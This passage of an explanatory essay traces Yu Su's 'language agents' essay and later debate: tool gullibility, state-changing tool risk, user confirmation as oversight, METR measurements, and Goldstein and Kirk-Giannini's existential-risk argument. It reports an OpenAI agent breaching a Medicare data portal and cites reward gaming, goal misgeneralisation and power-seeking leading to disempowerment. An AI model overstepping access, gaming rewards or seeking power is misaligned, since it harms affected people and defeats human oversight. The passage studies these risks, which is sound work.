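| All against the original answer | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for, two against | 63.3% | 75.4% |

The models almost always abandoned their original answers when given only contrary evidence. Earlier studies had found that models resisted such evidence, but those studies had mostly swapped names in existing text, which produced odd claims such as the Washington Monument being in London. Xie and colleagues also report a "strong confirmation bias" when the evidence is mixed. That describes GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which chose its original answer less than half the time when given one passage on each side.

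Contrary evidence often gave ChatGPT a chance to correct itself, since without any passages it got about as many of these questions wrong as right. But fluent false passages also persuaded the models. Su's slides call the models "highly receptive (or gullible?)", and the essay warns that a malicious tool could easily deceive them. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but an agent still has to decide when to believe a tool over its own memory.

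### Risk and oversight

A deceived agent can do more damage if it can also act. Su distinguishes read-only tools, such as a calculator, from state-changing tools, such as one that sends email. Misusing a read-only tool puts wrong or irrelevant information into the context, which may or may not matter later, but misusing a state-changing tool can do immediate harm. In his example, an agent mishears a colleague's name, "Sara", as "Satya" and sends a meeting invitation to the company's chief executive. At the time, most research on tools avoided this problem by using only read-only tools or a sandbox, a closed test environment.

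Su calls the risks of language agents "very serious". Agents inherit the problems of LLMs, such as bias, false statements and threats to privacy. They make some of these problems worse, notably the displacement of workers, and add new ones, especially irreversible actions.

Su's main safeguard is to have the user confirm consequential actions. The Outlook interface he had worked on did this before any action with side effects. But he concedes that relying too much on the user quickly becomes a burden, and that nobody had found a good general solution to this trade-off. People who have to approve every step may well stop reading what they approve. He still describes himself as "conservatively optimistic" that people will be able to tame these agents. In his 2024 slides, he writes more bluntly, "Agent safety research is far behind agent development and deployment."

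Agents have since become far more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that this figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It doubles roughly every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. Su was right to expect rapid improvement. But a 50% success rate is far below what he meant by robustness, and longer tasks make his trade-off worse, because a user who can check every email an agent wants to send can hardly check every step of what would take a person several days.

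In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach supports Su's 2024 complaint about safety research more than his 2023 optimism.

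The breach also shows a weakness in Su's division of tools. Someone who gets into a store of health data without permission can do serious harm just by reading it, so the risk of a read-only tool depends on what it can read. Asking the user to confirm only actions that change something would not prevent such harm.

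## How the essay was received and what Su has said since

### Other writing on language agents in 2023

Several researchers were writing about language agents in the summer of 2023, some of them before Su. Yao and Narasimhan (2023) complained in *Language Agents in the Digital World*, published on 24 July, that the term "language models" "substantially downplays" what these systems can do. They wanted to distinguish the new agents from language models, while Su wanted to distinguish them from earlier agents. A 2022 paper on WebShop that they co-wrote already had "grounded language agents" in its title. Su thanks Yao, among others, for discussions that helped his essay.

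They also explain the agents' importance differently. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had succeeded mostly in games, because games are cheap to simulate, while training robots is slow and expensive. Yao and Narasimhan argue that websites and software offer both realistic tasks and large-scale practice, and that a pretrained LLM can start work there with little further training. Their explanation is based on pretraining and the environment, and doesn't depend on thinking in words. It fits the *ReAct* experiments fairly well, since the LLM was competitive with earlier agents even without written thoughts.

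Yao and Narasimhan list four risks: mistakes that spread quickly, malicious use, lost jobs and an existential risk from human-level AI. They suggest human oversight and formal limits on an agent's actions to deal with mistakes, regulation for malicious use, and retraining for displaced workers. For existential risk, they call for research into how the models work and propose having language agents monitor each other. Su's list also includes mistakes and job losses, but leaves out malicious use and existential risk.

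*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) supplies much of the history that Su's essay lacks. It traces language agents back to production systems, which are sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. In an example from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Soar, a well-known design for a whole agent, keeps many rules in long-term memory and the agent's current perceptions and goals in working memory. It compares the two, ranks the possible actions and takes the best one. Such designs lost popularity partly because people had to write so many rules, and could do so only for situations that formal logic can describe.

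Sumers and colleagues suggest that an LLM can take the place of the hand-written rules. A production rule can rewrite a piece of text X as X followed by Y. An LLM does something similar, but with a probability for each possible continuation:

$$X \rightarrow X\,Y_i \quad \text{with probability } P(Y_i \mid X)$$

The program around the model does the job of Soar's decision procedure. The drawback is that people can read Soar's rules but not an LLM's billions of parameters. This approach is very close to what Su later called the agent-first view, because it starts with a classical agent and fits an LLM into it.

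Sumers and colleagues define language agents more loosely than Su does. They count any system that puts an LLM in a feedback loop with an environment, and they call the agent "cognitive" if it also uses the LLM to manage its internal state, for instance by reasoning. Their definition easily handles a robot that obeys spoken commands without reasoning in words, which was an awkward case for Su. When they introduce the term, they cite four works, including Weng's post and Yao and Narasimhan's essay, but not Su's essay. The omission means little, because their paper and his essay both date from September 2023.

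### Could language agents reduce existential risk?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Su's warnings suggest. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they argue that language agents make people less likely to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans for many different goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants store their observations, goals and plans as English sentences. An LLM reads the important ones and writes each inhabitant's plan for the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up wanting to run in a local election and spends the day asking for votes.

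Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design helps with three problems. The first is that rewards are hard to specify. Researchers tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. One can simply tell a language agent to stack the bricks. The second problem is that an agent may learn the wrong goal. One agent, trained to open chests where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys when it had plenty. A language agent whose written goal is to open chests should not collect keys it doesn't need. The third problem is that neural networks are hard to interpret, whereas an overseer can read a language agent's plans and stop any that are dangerous.

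They then apply this to estimates by Joe Carlsmith, who had broken the risk down into steps. Each probability below assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
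| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The overall risk falls about 200-fold in one example and about fivefold in the other. Elsewhere in the article, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they expect a roughly tenfold fall. The table shows how their judgements combine but is not independent evidence for them.

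None of this strictly contradicts Su. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they set misuse aside. In the Alignment Forum version of *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they add that they do not recommend making agents more capable, only that people who are going to invest in agents should choose language agents. Su is concerned with what happens when an LLM gains the power to act. A language agent could be safer than an equally powerful agent of another kind and still do a great deal of damage.

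Both arguments rely on people being able to read an agent's reasoning, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's relies on it far more and has become less convincing since 2023. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a written plan may leave out what matters. The contrast with reinforcement learning has also weakened. In *Computer Use* (2025), an essay on agents that operate ordinary software, Su describes AI labs building practice environments and reward models to train LLMs with reinforcement learning, which brings back the problem of specifying rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had also argued that the LLM inside an agent has no reason to mislead anyone, because nobody tells it that its output controls an agent. This is hard to maintain for a model that has trained on thousands of tasks as an agent.

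Inchul Yum raised a different objection in 2024. If language agents are easier to align, they are also easier for malicious people to use, so the strategy might make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that many of Yum's examples, such as wider surveillance, would follow from better computer vision and LLMs anyway. He also notes that Yum's table of harms omits the loss of control that language agents are supposed to prevent. That criticism is fair, but Kirk-Giannini doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the added risk of misuse, and he accepts that there may be a difficult trade-off.

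### From essay to tutorial

Su turned the essay into a talk with the same title and presented its argument to a larger research audience in a tutorial at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. Su gave the tutorial in Miami on 15 November 2024 with Diyi Yang (Stanford), Shunyu Yao (then at OpenAI) and Tao Yu (University of Hong Kong).

The tutorial's description repeats parts of the essay almost word for word. In the essay, Su proposes the name "language agents" "for language being their most salient trait", and the description changes "salient" to "distinct". The description also repeats the comparison with human evolution but is slightly more cautious, saying that AI "might be" following a similar path where the essay had "seems to be". The programme covered more than the essay did, with 45 minutes for Yu on applications, data and evaluation, and 35 minutes for Yang on multi-agent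 systems, safety and social impact.

The tutorial shows that three other specialists were willing to use Su's term for the subject, "language agents." It is weaker evidence that the essay persuaded anyone, because Su had thanked all three for discussions in 2023, and Yao had used the term before Su did.

Su's 2025 lecture material keeps the comparison of three generations, but most of it covers his group's research on memory, reasoning and planning. The first open question in *memory reasoning and planning of language agents* is how an agent can keep learning without losing what it already knows. His later work focused on this question.

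### Objections and the fate of the name

In his 2024 slides, Su quotes sceptics of language agents rather than critics of his essay. Besides the charge that agents are thin wrappers around LLMs, he quotes the claim that "autoregressive LLMs can never reason or plan". ("Autoregressive" means that they predict one word or fragment at a time.) Later results have undermined this claim. By 2025, as Su notes in *Computer Use*, several labs had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Another sceptic calls Auto-GPT "far from being a practical solution", which Su had more or less conceded in 2023.

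The more serious objections to Su's ideas also come from work that was not written in reply to him. Bender and Koller wrote about meaning three years before he proposed the textual twin world, and the study of *ReAct*'s brittleness is about that method's prompts.

Researchers also use other names for language agents. Chen's 2024 survey uses "large language model based autonomous agents". Su himself writes about "computer-use agents" in *Computer Use*, and NeoCognition (2026), the company he now runs, says it is developing "self-learning AI agents". He returns to "language agents" in a conference talk, *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), as the name for the stage that followed logical and neural agents. The term seems to work best in that historical role, because it stopped distinguishing one agent from another once most new agents ran on LLMs.

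### From language to expertise

Su's 2025 essay starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can easily do some things people find hard, such as playing draughts well, but do poorly at perception and movement, which a one-year-old can manage. Su sees a modern version in models that excel at mathematics and code but have trouble booking or buying something on a website. He wrote that agents in 2025 scored around 30–60% on academic tests of mostly simple tasks, while many real uses need about 95%. Those scores are a poor guide to today's agents, though his explanation for them may still hold.

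Su argues that every website and company system has its own rules. For example, one shop requires customers to log in before they pay, while another lets them pay first. Employees also know a lot that nobody has written down, such as who must approve which purchases. He finds it implausible that a single model could capture all of this, and expects reliable agents to be modular systems that adapt to where they work.

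This narrows what he had said about learning from text. In 2023 his exceptions were skills such as riding a bicycle, but by 2025 they included a good deal of office work. He had contrasted third-person and first-person learning in robots, and in *Computer Use* he applies the same contrast to software. A model trained on research papers learns only from the finished product, but an agent at a computer could learn from the searching, failed experiments and revisions that led to it, without new hardware.

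In his 2026 talk, Su distinguishes intelligence, the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem using the information at hand, from expertise, the ability to act reliably and efficiently in a domain. Expertise comes from experience in that domain. For example, an intelligent newcomer asked to schedule a meeting looks for a gap in everyone's calendar, while an expert also knows whose time takes priority and which appointments can move.

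Su thinks continual learning connects the two. He defines it as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior". These structures might be updated weights, an external store or a set of skills, and he believes agents need both weight updates and external memory. Without continual learning, a stronger model becomes "the world's smartest novice", which may try a hundred approaches to a problem because it has kept nothing from the last one.

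He then suggests that there may be a threshold, "escape intelligence", beyond which better learning would produce unlimited expertise without a stronger model. He presents this as a possibility and supports it with a diagram but no measurements. The idea would be hard to test now, since he lists how to define and measure expertise among the open questions.

His explanation of why agents do so well at programming is easier to assess. Code, error messages and test results are already text, so an agent can read its task, its work and much of its feedback in the same form. This supports Su's view in the 2023 essay that language gives these agents their strength. It also suggests that language helps agents most where people have already put the world into words or symbols, which is a more limited benefit than one would expect from a "universal interface".

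### NeoCognition

On 21 April 2026, NeoCognition announced $40 million in seed funding. Su, its chief executive, founded the company with Xiang Deng and Yu Gu, who had worked with him on Mind2Web. The backers include Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, and Luke Zettlemoyer, an AI researcher whom Su thanked in the 2023 essay. NeoCognition plans to build agents that learn how a particular workplace operates and become specialists in it.

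Su's case for the company is that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time. The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* notes that the company had no published benchmark to support this figure, but calls it broadly consistent with tests of coding agents. The bigger problem is that the figure means little without a description of the tasks, because even a very capable agent succeeds only half the time once the tasks are long enough, as METR's measurements show.

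Su now has a financial interest in this argument. If larger models will not supply expertise, companies have a reason to buy it from a firm like his, NeoCognition, which had about 15 employees and no public product when it announced its funding. But the underlying concern is older than the company. In 2023 Su already regarded precise updates to a model's memory and robust tool use as unsolved problems. His suggestion that existing models might already be good enough is newer and less well supported, and it is the part of the argument that benefits NeoCognition most.

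Su's later position mostly extends his 2023 argument. He still says that AI has entered "a new evolutionary stage" and that agents have gained something previously unique to humans. In the essay, this was the use of language for thought and communication, but in the talk it is a single neural representation that takes in several kinds of sensory input and also supports symbolic reasoning and communication, so language is now one part of a broader ability.

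Su has also, in effect, changed his mind about learning through repeated training. The essay treated language as the way to move beyond it, but he now thinks language agents need a better form of it before anyone can rely on them at work.
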